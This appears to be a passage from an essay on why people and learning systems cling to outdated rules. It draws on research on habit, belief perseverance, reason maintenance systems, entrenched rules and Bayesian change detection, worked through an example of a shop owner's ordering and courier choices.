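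These players' difficulty matters for outdated rules, even though the rules of chess had not changed, because it makes reviews less reliable. The price-setting formulas assume that an agent who reviews a price learns the best one. If each review independently has a one-in-two chance of finding the better rule, an agent will need two on average. But the second review may not be independent if the old solution draws the agent's attention to the same places again. Asking somebody who has never used the old rule could then be more useful than thinking for longer.

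Sheridan and Reingold (2013), in *The Mechanisms and Boundary Conditions of the Einstellung Effect in Chess*, found a limit to the effect. When the familiar move was good but not the best, players who chose it kept looking at it, while the experts who found the best move gradually stopped. When the familiar move was a blunder, none of the experts and only a minority of the novices chose it. People therefore seem less likely to repeat a familiar solution when its result is visibly bad. This is consistent with the failures in the jar task after 40 practice problems, because chess players can avoid a blunder by choosing any sound move, while the jar solvers had to discover the one method that worked.

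### Stored values and plans

Researchers now run versions of these tests on people and language models, but a failure to switch doesn't by itself show what the solver has learned. Theories of learning distinguish two ways of choosing an action. The solver can use a *cached value*, a single stored score for how good the action has been, or it can plan by working out what the action will lead to and how much that outcome is worth now.

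A simple rule for updating the score after each outcome is

new Q = Q + a(r − Q)

where Q is the score, r is the reward just received, and a is the learning rate, a number between 0 and 1. If a = 0.1, the score moves a tenth of the way towards the latest reward.

Suppose a woman has lunch every day at a café whose meals are worth 10 to her, so Q = 10. Then the cook leaves, and the meals are worth only 2. She knows that another café nearby offers lunches worth 5. If she always goes to the café with the higher score, her score for the old one drops to 9.2 after the first bad lunch and 8.5 after the second. After nine it is about 5.1, still slightly ahead, and after ten it is 4.8. She therefore eats ten bad lunches before she switches, and each is worth 3 less to her than lunch at the other café.

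A planner remembers that good lunches depend on the cook. If somebody tells her that the cook has left and what the food is like now, she compares 2 with 5 and switches the same day. But she has to know what the lunches depend on and think it through, whereas a score is ready to use. Planning also doesn't help if she hasn't heard that the cook has left.

A higher learning rate would shorten the delay, but it would also make the woman overreact. If a were 0.7, one bad lunch would lower the score to 4.4, and she would leave even if the cook were only off sick for the day.

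Her score for a café also changes only when she eats there. If her usual café stays at 10 while the other improves from 5 to 12, her score for the other stays at 5, and she has no disappointing meals to learn from. The optional jar problems were similar because the long method kept giving correct answers.

### Testing for a habit

Experimenters separate the two kinds of choice with a test called *outcome devaluation*. In a typical version, they train a hungry rat to press a lever for food. Then, away from the lever, they make the food unattractive, either by letting the rat eat its fill or by making it ill after eating. They then return the lever but deliver no food, and compare how often the rat presses with how often other rats do when their food is still attractive.

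A rat that plans should press the lever less straight away, because pressing leads to food it no longer wants. A rat that relies on a cached value should press as much as before, because it has not yet received the unwanted food by pressing. Experimenters withhold the food during the test because otherwise the cached value would start to fall, and both kinds of rat would eventually slow down. Moderately trained rats usually press less after devaluation, while rats with much more training often continue.

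The test is a controlled version of asking the shop owner how long her supplier takes and then watching what she orders.

Researchers disagree about how well extra practice makes people keep working for a reward they no longer want. In the laboratory, it often fails to. This may be because a few sessions of pressing buttons are too little practice compared with years of everyday repetition, or because the tasks are so simple that planning remains easy. Even when participants do keep pressing, the result is hard to interpret, since they may have misunderstood the instructions or may press because doing so has no downside.

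People may also have a habit but override it when they have time to think. Some older water-jar results fit this idea. Shulman reports that Luchins found people more likely to keep using the long method under time pressure. Milton Rokeach, another psychologist, found the same when he gave people less time between seeing a problem and writing the answer. But hurried people also have less time to discover a new method, so these experiments don't show that habit made them keep using the long one.

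### Repetition beyond reward

Shulman also got a result with rats that a cached value doesn't easily explain. Ten hungry rats learned to take a short, direct path to food. After ten runs, he used a harness to make them take a long zigzag path about fifty times. When he removed the harness, they took the long path far more often than they had at the start. If the rats had kept a higher score for the short path, they should have gone back to it. The harness may have taught them that the short path was closed, but repetition itself may also have made them favour the long one.

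In 2020, the psychologist Samuel Gershman proposed that such repetition, called perseveration, results from keeping a policy simple. A policy is a complete set of choices for different situations, and it is complex if the action depends heavily on the situation. If the shop owner orders six weeks ahead from every supplier, she doesn't need to consider which one she is dealing with, so her policy has no complexity. If half of her orders should go in six weeks ahead and half one week ahead, getting them all right takes one bit of information per order.

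For an agent that wants high rewards but can handle only limited complexity, the best policy has this form:

probability of action a in situation s ∝ P(a) × e^(βQ(s,a))

Here P(a) is how often the agent takes the action across all situations, and Q(s,a) is the action's value in the current situation. β is higher when the agent has the capacity for a more complex policy. Suppose the agent takes one action 90% of the time and another 10% of the time, and the rarer action has a value one unit higher in the current situation. The agent then chooses the rarer action only about 23% of the time if β = 1, but about 69% if β = 3.

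In this account, agents keep applying a rule where it has become wrong partly because it is still useful elsewhere. If most of the owner's suppliers still need six weeks, she is more likely to keep ordering six weeks ahead from the one that doesn't. Some of this repetition is efficient. But the frequencies in P(a) come from past behaviour, so after a widespread change they may favour an action that no longer suits most situations.

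The share-picking experiment that Arndt Bröder and Stefanie Schiffer published in 2006 shows how hard it is to tell these explanations apart outside a model. Most of the participants who had learned take-the-best kept using it after the payoffs changed, even when they were given a hint about the change. This doesn't prove that a cached value was responsible, though it looks like habit because a planner should respond to news. The hint didn't reveal which strategy now paid better, so a planner would have had to buy more information to find out, and might also have stayed with the old routine.

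### When an early explanation lingers

People can also keep part of an old explanation without having practised any particular action. In an experiment by Grass and colleagues, for example, participants learned to predict the success of projects from their colour and playing-card suit. The design added a variable without changing any payoff.

A project's chance of success depended only on its suit. Projects with one suit succeeded 80% of the time, and those with the other succeeded 20% of the time. But three-quarters of the projects of one colour had the good suit, compared with a quarter of those of the other colour. Someone who saw only the colours would therefore find success rates of 65% and 35%, and would be right to use colour as a guide until they could see the suits.

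Participants who had first seen the suits estimated on average that colour still made a difference of 4.7 percentage points, while those who had started with colour estimated 7.3 points. Both groups put the suit's effect at roughly 30 points, half its true size. The participants who had started with colour had therefore learned as much about the suit as the others, but they had not fully stopped believing that colour mattered.

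Grass and colleagues describe the revision as a weighted average:

final belief = γ × belief from the full data + (1 − γ) × earlier belief

The weight γ is between 0 and 1 and rises with the effort a person puts into the second stage. A person who makes no effort keeps the earlier belief, while enough effort replaces it with the "belief from the full data". That belief can still be wrong, because it depends on how the person reasons. Some participants, for example, judged colour and suit separately and then combined the two judgements, ignoring that colour and suit were correlated.

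To test the role of effort, the researchers compared how long people spent on each stage, then divided them at the median. They estimated how closely each group's final beliefs followed the success rates for colour alone, where 0% would be correct:

| Relative time spent on revision | Started with suit | Started with colour |
|---|---|---|
| Less than the median | 15% | 31% |
| More than the median | 16% | 18% |

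The lag came almost entirely from people who spent relatively little time revising. The 2-point difference among the others was too small to distinguish from chance. The pattern remained when the researchers accounted for participants' reasoning styles.

This evidence about effort is weaker than the evidence about lingering beliefs, which came from randomly assigning participants to colour or suit. Participants chose how long to spend, and those who hurried through the second stage may have differed in other ways. Grass and colleagues had also planned to measure effort by whether people reopened the data table, but a technical fault left those records incomplete, so they relied on time. Time is an imperfect measure in any case, because the chess players who missed the shorter mate had also kept searching. Those players had to find the alternative themselves, whereas a new column in the table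 pointed the participants choosing projects to the suit.

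## Rules kept without a record of their reasons

The shop owner may know that her supplier now delivers in a week and still order six weeks ahead, either out of habit or because nobody remembers why the rule says six weeks. Suppose she sells the shop, and the new owner finds only the words "order six weeks ahead" in the order book. He reads the supplier's email about the warehouse and believes it, but he doesn't connect it with his orders. If he thinks about the six weeks at all, he may suppose that his predecessor wanted a reserve for busy months.

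He has kept the rule but not the reasons for it. Unlike the first owner, he has heard that circumstances have changed, but he can't tell that the change is a reason to reconsider the rule.

### Old laws with new explanations

In *The Common Law* (1881), Oliver Wendell Holmes describes a pattern he considered very common in history. A custom, belief or need gives rise to a rule and then disappears, "but the rule remains". Once people have forgotten the original reason, someone thinks of a new one that suits the times, and lawyers gradually reshape the rule to fit it.

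Holmes's main example is liability for harm done by animals, slaves and objects. Roman law from 451 BC required the owner of an animal that had caused damage either to hand it over or to pay. Later Roman lawyers explained this as a limit on the owner's liability, since it would be unfair for him to lose more than the animal itself. Holmes thinks surrender came first, because the victim wanted revenge on the animal, and payment was added later as a way to buy him off. As evidence, Holmes points out that the victim sued whoever owned the animal at the time of the lawsuit, even if somebody else had failed to control it. The owner of a wild animal also stopped being liable the moment it escaped, because he no longer owned it, whereas a law against carelessness would have held him liable for the escape. By Holmes's time the law did hold him liable, and lawyers said that he was at fault for keeping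 such a creature at all.

An odder rule, which survived into the nineteenth century, required an English indictment for homicide to state the value of the object that caused the death, so that the king could claim it as "an accursed thing".

Holmes reconstructs this history from old texts, and he allows that one could trace many of the rules to the seizure of property as security instead of to revenge. He claims only that "scrutiny and revision are justified" once people learn that the accepted reason came after the rule, not that the old rules are bad. A reason invented later may still be a good one, in which case keeping the rule isn't stickiness.

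That conclusion applies to the shop. A reserve for busy months may be sensible, but nobody chose six weeks for that purpose, and the right reserve might be two weeks or ten. The invented reason also makes the new owner less likely to look for the real one.

### The case for forgetting

One remedy is to remember why one believes things and to drop a belief when its support fails, as the foundations theory of belief recommends. Gilbert Harman argued against this theory in *Change in View* (1986). According to Feldman's (1989) review, Harman thought that people generally can't remember their original justifications and shouldn't try to, because they would clutter their minds with information they don't need. If people had to abandon every belief whose justification they had lost, they would have to abandon most of what they believe. Harman preferred a coherence theory, under which people should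 give up a belief only when they come to believe that their reasons for it were no good.

The philosopher Peter Gärdenfors also argued, on economic grounds, that tracking the sources of beliefs takes far more effort than it is worth, because justifications rarely fail and most beliefs therefore remain justified even if nobody tracks them. Doyle (1992) quotes the argument at length in *Reason Maintenance and Belief Revision*.

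Forgetting a reason is also different from discovering that it was wrong. Schwarz, in *Dynamic Rationality and Disproportionate Belief*, considers people whose evidence gets worse over time. He argues that they should keep the beliefs their earlier evidence supported, because dropping those beliefs would predictably make them less accurate. By the same argument, an owner shouldn't start doubting her ordering rule just because she has lost her old delivery notes.

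But if she has forgotten the reason altogether, she can't tell when it no longer holds. Harman's theory lets her keep the rule until she believes that the reason for it is no good, and she can't come to believe that if she doesn't know what the reason was. Forgetting therefore does little harm until circumstances change and she keeps applying a rule that is no longer justified.

Feldman takes a middle position, arguing that people who lose their original justification for a belief often acquire a new one. For example, he had forgotten how he first learned that Mario Cuomo was governor of New York, but he knew that he was usually right about prominent politicians and that nobody had corrected him recently. If he believed that next Sunday's picnic would be sunny without a forecast or similar general support, his belief would be unjustified.

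The new owner could similarly say that the shop has used the six-week rule for years without trouble. How strongly this supports the rule depends on whether he would have heard about any trouble. Nobody complains to a shopkeeper that his goods have arrived too early, whereas people do correct a man who names the wrong governor.

### Beliefs that survive a retraction

People can keep a belief even after learning exactly which evidence for it was false. *Perseverance in self-perception and social perception* (Ross, Lepper and Hubbard, 1975) reports two experiments with a total of 60 female high-school students and 144 female undergraduates. Participants tried to distinguish genuine suicide notes from fake ones, and the experimenters told them they had done well or badly. The experimenters then revealed that they had chosen these results at random in advance. The participants understood and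 accepted this, but the false results still influenced how they rated their own ability and how well they expected to do in future. In the second experiment, observers who had watched the task and overheard the explanation also kept their first impressions of the participants.

Harman took such evidence as a sign that people don't keep track of what supports their beliefs. That fits the shop's new owner better than it fits these students, who didn't have to remember which evidence mattered because the experimenters had just told them. Ross and colleagues discuss another possibility, that people may be biased in how they explain an outcome to themselves. A student who thought she had done well might have recalled other times she had judged people correctly. Those memories would still look like evidence after the experimenters had withdrawn the score. If so, her belief had gained new reasons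 much as Holmes's laws did, but far more quickly.

Ross and his colleagues also tried a fuller debriefing, in which they discussed how first impressions can persist in this way. It generally removed the participants' mistaken beliefs about themselves. The result suggests that correcting the premise may not be enough, and that people also need to know what else they may have concluded from it.

*Rethinking the debriefing paradigm* (2012) argues that Harman's coherence theory doesn't make the students' persistence rational, because a debriefing positively undermines their belief, and even under that theory a person should then give it up. The new owner has a better excuse, since nobody has told him that the supplier's email undermines his rule.

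### A program that stores the reasons

Jon Doyle's own approach was to make a computer keep the records that people don't. In 1979 he published a program called a *truth maintenance system*, later renamed a reason maintenance system, which stores statements together with the reasons for them. Each reason has three parts:

(I, O, c)

Statement c holds if every statement in list I holds and no statement in list O holds. The program keeps a statement only if it can trace a noncircular argument for the statement.

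The shop's rule needs two reasons:

1. ({ }, {the supplier has announced a new delivery time}, delivery takes six weeks)
2. ({delivery takes six weeks}, { }, order six weeks ahead)

The first reason makes six-week delivery the default until the supplier announces something else. The second records that the rule "order six weeks ahead" depends on that delivery time. When the owner enters the supplier's announcement, the first reason stops applying because the announcement is on its O list. "Delivery takes six weeks" has no other reason, so the program withdraws it. The second reason then fails, and the program withdraws "order six weeks ahead" too. The owner doesn't need to notice that the announcement affects her orders.

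She needs to enter the email, because the program only works with what people put into it. It also won't find a replacement rule, so the shop now has no ordering rule unless somebody has also entered a reason that leads from one-week delivery to ordering one week ahead.

The program also can't distinguish good reasons from bad ones. It keeps a rule as long as one independent reason remains, which is sensible if six weeks of stock also protects the shop against strikes at the port. But if the new owner had entered his unsupported guess about busy months as a second reason, the program would have kept the rule even after the email.

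Doyle uses this feature to answer Harman, who held that a person may go on accepting something "in the absence of a special reason not to". A programmer can simply enter that principle as one more reason for each statement. For the shop's rule, it would be:

({ }, {somebody has directly challenged the ordering rule}, order six weeks ahead)

With this addition, the program keeps the ordering rule after the email, because the supplier has contradicted only the delivery time. The same program can therefore follow either theory. The remaining dispute is whether the absence of a challenge should count in a rule's favour, and for the shop's rule it shouldn't count for much.

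### What the records cost

Doyle estimates the computing time needed to update the records. If every O list is empty, the time grows at worst with the cube of the number of statements involved, so twice as many statements could take eight times as long, though the increase is usually much smaller. If some O lists have entries, the worst case in a typical system grows exponentially. If each extra statement doubled the time, 20 more would multiply it by about a million. The shop's default about delivery times has an entry in its O list, as do most everyday assumptions.

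Doyle objects that Gärdenfors never compared the resources needed to keep reasons with those needed for his own alternative, in which an agent ranks its beliefs by how reluctant it is to give them up and drops the lowest-ranked ones first. The ranking has to change as the agent learns which beliefs support which. If the ranking contains all the information in the reasons, Doyle argues, keeping it up to date should take about as many resources as keeping the reasons. He doesn't calculate the amounts exactly, but his argument shows that Gärdenfors can't assume the ranking needs fewer.

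A written reason could save the shop owner around £270 a year. With the earlier figures, her best plan was a £400 review about every two and a half years, at an average cost of roughly £320 a year, including the waste between reviews. Suppose the order book contains the note "six weeks, because delivery takes six weeks", and phoning the supplier to check costs £4 of her time. The same formula, with £4 in place of £400, gives a call every three months and an average cost of about £32 a year. She still needs a full review when the delivery time changes, which adds £20 a year on average and brings the total to about £52.

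The saving is smaller if the rule also depends on other conditions. The six weeks also depends on the pace of sales, the cost of storage and the supplier staying in business, and a phone call about delivery times won't reveal whether any of these has changed. Nobody can write down every assumption behind a rule, so anyone who keeps such notes, including people who design memory files for AI agents, has to choose a few. The most useful are those that might well change and are easy to check.

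### Rules that are meant to ignore their reasons

People often adopt a rule precisely so that nobody will reopen the question each time, so a rule that disappears as soon as its reason does is not always ideal. *Rules and the Rule of Law* (Schauer, 1991) summarises an account of such rules from Schauer's book *Playing by the Rules*, using a minimum driving age of 16 as one example. The age limit is meant to ensure that only responsible people drive, but some 15-year-olds would drive responsibly and some older people don't. If officials make an exception whenever the purpose calls for one, they are really deciding by the purpose, and the limit is only a rule of thumb. In Schauer's account, a true rule is *entrenched*, which means that people have a reason to follow it even where it produces the wrong result.

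Judith Wagner DeCew, reviewing the book, explains that Schauer doesn't consider a rule defective just because it covers too many cases or too few. The shop can illustrate why. Suppose the first owner, while delivery still takes six weeks, leaves the ordering to an assistant. Six weeks is right for 95 orders out of 100. If the assistant judges every order for himself, he spots four of the five exceptions but also makes ten exceptions he shouldn't. That is 11 mistakes, compared with five if he always follows the rule, so the owner is right to tell him to follow it even when he feels sure an order is different.

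Before the warehouse opened, the rule's five mistakes were worth accepting because it got the other 95 orders right. Once the warehouse opens, the rule gets all 100 wrong, so the assistant can't make more mistakes than the rule does, even if his judgement is no better than before. This defence of entrenchment therefore covers a rule that gives the wrong result in some cases, but not one whose purpose has disappeared.

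Schauer has another argument, based on his view that rules are largely a way of allocating power. A police officer who enforces a limit of 55 miles an hour decides how fast a car was going, but she has no authority to decide which speeds are legal. In the same way, the owner may not want her assistant to decide that the ordering rule is obsolete. He could also be wrong about that, especially if he doesn't know why she adopted it, which is the danger behind the advice known as Chesterton's fence. He might therefore be right to keep ordering six weeks ahead until she changes the rule. But she has the authority to change it, so the argument doesn't justify her leaving it in place.

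Schauer also describes a compromise, *rule-sensitive particularism*, in which people decide each case on its merits but count the value of having a rule among those merits. Someone who reasoned this way would usually drop a rule that had lost its purpose, unless other people still relied on it.

The owner can keep the rule firm and also record the reason for it. She can forbid her assistant to make exceptions and still tell him that the six weeks is based on the delivery time, so that he knows to forward the supplier's email to her.

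## Telling a changed world from bad luck

The supplier's email is unusually clear evidence that circumstances have changed. More often, an agent sees only that a rule has started to give bad results, and even a good rule sometimes does that. Suppose the shop also posts parcels to customers, and the owner's rule is to use a courier that delivers 90% of them on time, while a rival delivers 85%. If the first courier loses some of its drivers and its rate drops to 60%, she should switch. But she sees only that some parcels are late, which also happened before the rate dropped.

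Whether she should suspect a change depends partly on how often such changes happen. The *hazard rate* is the chance that the current regime ends in a given period. When she gave her supplier a one-in-twenty chance each year of changing its delivery time, she was assuming a hazard rate of 5% a year. Suppose the courier's rate is 1% per parcel, so a regime lasts 100 parcels on average.

It also depends on how strongly each result points to a change. The *likelihood ratio* is the probability of the result in the new regime divided by its probability in the old one. A late parcel has a 40% chance in the new regime and a 10% chance in the old, so its ratio is 4. A punctual parcel has a ratio of 60/90, or 2/3. After each parcel,

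new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

If the owner starts with odds of 1 to 99 that the courier has changed, one late parcel raises them to 4 to 99, a probability of about 4%. Three in a row raise the probability to 39%, and four raise it to 72%.

The probability is only 39% because good couriers are much more common than bad ones at the start. A good courier delivers three particular parcels late only once in 1,000 times, but of 100,000 shops in her position, 99,000 still have a good courier, and 99 of those get three late parcels in a row. The other 1,000 have a bad courier, and 64 of those get three late parcels in a row. So only 64 of the 163 shops with three late parcels, or 39%, have a courier that has changed.

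Results are usually mixed, and it takes between three and four punctual parcels to cancel the effect of a late one. The good courier delivers nine punctual parcels for each late one, so the odds of a change tend to fall. The bad courier delivers only one and a half for each late one, so the odds tend to rise, and they become even after about 15 parcels on average. If the courier's new rate is 80%, a late parcel only doubles the odds, and they take about 100 parcels to become even. The smaller the decline, the longer it therefore goes unnoticed. In this example, the smaller decline also causes more extra late parcels before she notices it, about ten compared with four or five.

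### How a change detector works

This calculation assumes that the courier got worse before the first parcel or not at all, and so ignores any change during the trials. A change detector allows for one at any point. A standard Bayesian version has four steps:

1. Start with the odds that the change has already happened. If the owner has just made sure that all is well, they are zero.
2. Before each parcel, allow for a change since the last one by adding the hazard rate h to the odds and dividing by 1 − h.
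3. Multiply by the likelihood ratio of the result.
4. Raise the alarm if the odds have passed a chosen threshold. Otherwise, return to step 2.

The second and third steps together are

new odds = (old odds + h)/(1 − h) × likelihood ratio

Massey and Wu (2005) use an equivalent formula as their standard of correct reasoning in *Detecting Regime Shifts*. That formula covers only one change. More elaborate detectors keep a probability for every possible date of the latest change, so they can handle repeated changes.

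The second step makes little difference at first, raising the probability of a change after three late parcels in a row from 39% to 46%. It matters much more after a long run of success. Suppose 20 parcels arrive on time and then the courier gets worse. An owner who skips the second step treats those 20 parcels as evidence about the courier today. Her odds of a change fall to about three in a million, and she would need ten late parcels in a row to think a change more likely than not. If she includes the step, the odds level off at about 1 to 48 during the good run, and three late parcels are enough. An agent who treats old successes as evidence about the present therefore becomes harder to persuade of a change the longer a rule has worked. This can produce excess stickiness even in someone who has no habit to break and updates carefully after every result.

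The owner also has to choose the threshold. A low one catches changes quickly but gives more false alarms:

| Probability of a change that triggers the alarm | Share of alarms that are false, at most | Average delay if the new rate is 60% | Average delay if the new rate is 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 in 2 | 15 parcels | 100 parcels |
| 90% | 1 in 10 | 22 parcels | 150 parcels |
| 99% | 1 in 100 | 30 parcels | 210 parcels |

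These delays are approximate and come from the simpler calculation, without the second step. The full detector would be faster, but its user would face the same choice. The best threshold depends on how much the user loses by switching, as it does with prices, and on how much the user loses by missing a real change.

### Rules that are almost always right

When missing a change would be disastrous, an agent should act on the possibility of one even while it is still unlikely. Scott Alexander's essay *Heuristics That Almost Always Work*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, describes a security guard who hears noises at night. Each time he checks, it is the wind, so he stops checking. His rule is right 99.9% of the time, but Alexander points out that a rock with "THERE ARE NO ROBBERS" written on it could do the same job. Suppose, for illustration, that a check costs £1 of the guard's time and a missed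 robbery costs £20,000. If one noise in 1,000 is a robber, ignoring a noise costs £20 on average, so he should check every time, even though he will almost always find nothing.

Nothing has changed in the guard's world, so his rule isn't sticky in the sense used here. The same is true of Alexander's volcano, which has a constant one-in-1,000 chance of erupting each year. But an adviser who always says that the old regime still holds has the same kind of record. He is right every time until the regime changes, which is the only time anyone needs his advice.

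Alexander uses the volcano to show how such advisers come to be trusted. The queen punishes honest vulcanologists for their occasional false alarms and promotes members of a cult who always say that the volcano isn't erupting. After 500 years, only cultists are left to advise her successor, and the volcano erupts. Their perfect record is very weak evidence of skill, since a volcano like this has about a 61% chance of staying quiet for 500 years whatever anyone predicts.

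The cultists' agreement isn't evidence either. Alexander warns that someone who is 99.9% sure of a rule might become 99.999% sure after several experts agree, even though the experts were only applying the same rule. If the experts would say "no eruption" whether or not one was coming, their agreement has a likelihood ratio of 1, and the listener should stay at 99.9%.

The essay uses invented cases and gives no evidence of how common such experts are. It also does not follow that people should raise the alarm more often in general, because false alarms can also do harm. Massey and Wu give one real example of a false alarm and one of a missed change. In the late 1980s, Xerox moved significant resources into a new X-ray method of making semiconductors because Japanese manufacturers seemed to be adopting it, but the industry never made the shift. The bicycle maker Schwinn dismissed mountain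 bikes as a fad in the late 1970s and lost its dominance of the American market. They acknowledge that such stories need caution because the right answer is much easier to see afterwards.

### Watching the signal and neglecting the system

Massey and Wu therefore tested people in games where the right answer was always known. A computer drew balls from a "red" urn, which contained more red balls than blue. Before any draw, it might switch to a "blue" urn with the opposite mix, and it then stayed there. In some games the urns had 60% and 40% red balls, so each ball was a noisy signal. In others they had 90% and 10%, so the signals were precise. The hazard rate ranged from 2% to 20% per ball. Participants could see all these figures throughout.

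In the first study, 40 people each watched 18 sequences of ten balls and, after each ball, stated the probability of a switch. They tended to underreact to blue balls. In the games with the most precise signals and the highest hazard rate, a blue ball should typically have raised their estimate by 23 percentage points but raised it by 12. In the noisiest and most stable games, the estimate should have risen by about 6 points but rose by 2.

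Massey and Wu had predicted a larger shortfall in the first case. Their explanation, which they call *system neglect*, is that people respond mainly to the signal (the colours of the balls) and too little to the system that produces it (the mix in the urns and the hazard rate). People who react in much the same way everywhere will react too little where signals are precise and changes are common, and too much where signals are noisy and changes are rare.

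The shortfall was larger in points but smaller as a proportion of the correct increase, so those two figures alone are weak support for the prediction. A statistical model fitted to all the estimates supported it more clearly, and so did the second study, in which 32 students judged sequences that called for nearly the same answer in very different systems. For example, three red balls followed by three blue ones, from similar urns that rarely switch, give a 41% chance of a switch. So does red, red, blue, red, blue, red from very different urns that switch often. If the earlier pattern had come only from random errors around the right answer, these cases should have produced similar estimates. Instead, participants gave higher estimates when the colours suggested a change but the system didn't. For 29 of the 32 students, most comparisons fitted the prediction.

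In the third study, 50 students predicted the colour of the next ball, for nine cents per correct answer. They got 64% right, compared with 69% for a perfect reasoner. This time they overreacted overall, changing their prediction after 16.1% of balls when 11.3% would have been correct. In the noisiest and most stable games, they first bet on blue when the true probability of a switch averaged only 11%, but in the most precise and unstable games they waited until it averaged 90%.

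Ideally, players bet on blue as soon as a switch is more likely than not, but the 90% figure makes them look slower than they were. In those games, a single blue ball can raise the true probability from under a third to over 70%, so even a perfect player would often first bet on blue when the probability was already well above 50%. The 11% figure is harder to explain this way, though some of those early bets may have been guesses.

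The newest replication, Wang, Wu and Wu (2026), in *Regime shift detection and neurocomputational substrates for under and overreactions to change*, used the same kind of game with 30 people in a brain scanner. The researchers estimated which figures would account for each person's answers if the person had otherwise reasoned correctly. On average, these were:

| What participants were told | True figure | Figure that fits their answers |
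|---|---|---|
| Hazard rate per ball | 1% | 3.7% |
| | 5% | 5.2% |
| | 10% | 6.5% |
| Likelihood ratio of a blue ball | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| | 3 | 2.3 |
| | 9 | 3.5 |

People treated a tenfold difference in the hazard rate as less than twofold, and they shrank a sixfold difference in the strength of the signal (the likelihood ratio) by almost as much. People who distorted one more strongly did not clearly distort the other more or less, so these may be separate errors.

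The second error also appeared in a control experiment where the urn never switched, and *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, a 2021 paper, reports the same pattern, so it seems to be a general feature of how people weigh evidence. The psychologists Dale Griffin and Amos Tversky described it in 1992. Massey and Wu illustrate their finding with a coin that lands on one side 70% of the time, though nobody knows which side. If the finding holds, four heads in five tosses will do more to convince people that the coin favors heads than 32 heads in 60. The second result is stronger evidence, because only the difference between the number of heads and tails matters here, and that difference is four in the second result and three in the first.

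In ordinary life, people aren't told the hazard rate. An agent that assumes a middling rate everywhere will make these errors even if the rest of its reasoning is perfect. According to *An Evolutionary Analysis of Narrative Selection* (2025), Mirko Kremer and colleagues found similar behaviour in 2011 when they asked people to make forecasts without telling them how the process worked. Li, Massey and Wu (2013) report in *Learning to detect change* that average performance improved with experience, but that participants learned almost nothing in some of the 12 environments. How much they learned depended heavily on how consistent the feedback was.

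### Learning how fast the world changes

People can also learn the hazard rate from experience, at least roughly. If they do, their learning rate should be higher in a world that changes often, because old results soon stop being informative. For the woman choosing between cafés, a higher learning rate means that each lunch moves her opinion further.

Behrens, Woolrich and colleagues, in *Learning the value of information in an uncertain world* (2007), tested whether people adjust their learning rates in this way. Eighteen participants repeatedly chose between blue and green. In a stable phase of 120 trials, blue was correct 75% of the time. In a volatile phase of 170 trials, the better colour was correct 80% of the time but switched every 30 or 40 trials. Half the participants had the volatile phase first. Nobody told them how often the better colour would switch, but their learning rates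 were higher in the volatile phase and, on average, close to those of a Bayesian model that estimated the volatility as it went along. That model also predicted their choices better than simpler models with learning rates fitted to each person.

This is compatible with system neglect, although the two findings seem to conflict. Massey and Wu's participants did take some account of the hazard rate, but too little. Behrens and colleagues compared only two phases, and their participants experienced the changes instead of reading a percentage.

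A high learning rate, like a low alarm threshold, can make a learner overreact to chance. Chalmers and Luczak (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning with Brain-Inspired Modulation can Improve Adaptation to Environmental Changes*, simulated a learner with seven options whose payoffs changed every 100 steps. With a high learning rate, it quickly dropped a preferred option whose payoff had fallen, but it sometimes settled on a poor replacement after one lucky reward. They then scaled each adjustment by how likely the learner had been to choose that option. The learner still abandoned a preferred option quickly when its payoff fell, but it needed more evidence before adopting a new one, and it collected more reward. With many options, this caution hurt performance because the learner spent too long comparing them.

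Volatility is also easy to confuse with noise, since both produce surprises. *Humans adapt rationally to approximate estimates of uncertainty* (Pulcu and Browning, 2025) gives the example of a slow drive to work. If a lorry has broken down, the driver should take the same route tomorrow, but if roadworks have begun, she should try another. So when journey times vary a lot by chance, a single slow drive should change her mind less.

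Pulcu and Browning varied volatility and noise separately in a game with 70 participants. Learning rates rose with volatility, as they should, but didn't consistently fall with noise. When volatility was low, more noise even raised learning rates, as if participants had mistaken bad luck for a change. A Bayesian model behaved similarly once the researchers made it estimate both quantities coarsely, at the extreme as just "high" or "low". People may therefore be trying to tell noise from change but unable to measure either precisely. *The relationship between anxious traits and learning about changes in stochasticity* (2025) also found no general fall in learning rates when noise was high.

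A much larger experiment had a different result. Fang and Piray (2026), in *Dissociating volatility and stochasticity reveals transdiagnostic computational signatures of psychopathology*, asked 2,532 people to catch bags of coins dropped by a hidden bird. The bird's movements were the volatility, and the wind that blew the bags off course was the noise. On average, participants adjusted correctly to both. The story may have helped by giving them two separate causes to look for.

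Many people differed greatly from the average. Fang and Piray identified 349 participants who learned faster when there was more noise, and so treated bad luck as change. Another 315 learned more slowly when the bird moved more, and so treated change as bad luck. A further 526 clearly adjusted in the right direction to both noise and movement, and the rest fitted none of the three groups. The size of each group depends on the cut-offs the researchers chose, but mistakes in both directions were common. The first group scored higher than the second on anxiety and depression, and the second scored higher on gambling and related problems, though these differences were small.

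The same person may therefore keep an old rule too long in one setting and drop it too soon in another, and two people in the same setting may err in opposite directions. System neglect predicts that a company will be slow to adapt in a market that changes often and gives clear signals, while a company in a stable market with erratic sales will react to chance swings. Advising both to be more responsive would help the first and harm the second. The experiments left out some reasons for keeping old rules, such as having a business that depends on them. Massey and Wu suspect that a retailer with shops to protect would be slower to believe in a change than one selling online.

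They recommend working harder to find out how reliable the signals are and how often the system changes. The shop owner could check her records for how many parcels arrived late in a normal month and how many times in ten years a courier's service got worse. She would learn more from those two figures about how to interpret the next three late parcels than she could from the parcels themselves, provided her rule lets her see its failures at all.

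## Failures the rule itself hides, and what brings them to light

Suppose the owner's courier still delivers 90% of her parcels on time, but the rival has improved from 85% to 97%. Her rule is now out of date, but even a perfect change detector would miss this because her own deliveries haven't changed. The woman who always eats at the same café had the same problem. The owner could discover the rival's improvement by sending some parcels with it, but her rule is to send them all with the first courier.

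Someone who overrates a courier will use it and soon discover the mistake, but someone who underrates one will avoid it and get no evidence against their opinion. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, call this the *hot stove effect*, after a cat that burns itself on a hot stove and, as Fujikawa writes in *On the relative importance of the hot stove effect*, would never jump even on a cold one.

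Denrell and March show that anyone who repeats what has worked becomes biased against risky options and new ones. A risky option is more likely to do badly at first by chance, and a new one may do badly at first because its user is still learning. The bias can arise without a timid character or a conservative company culture, though an observer might blame either. Learners who are slow, imprecise or forgetful are less biased because they take longer to reject an option, but they also stay longer with options that really are bad.

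### Why a low opinion lasts

People rarely avoid an option completely. A firm that prefers graduates of one university still hires a few from another when it runs short. *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* (Denrell, 2024) proves that beliefs remain biased despite these occasional trials, as long as a worse first impression leads to fewer later trials.

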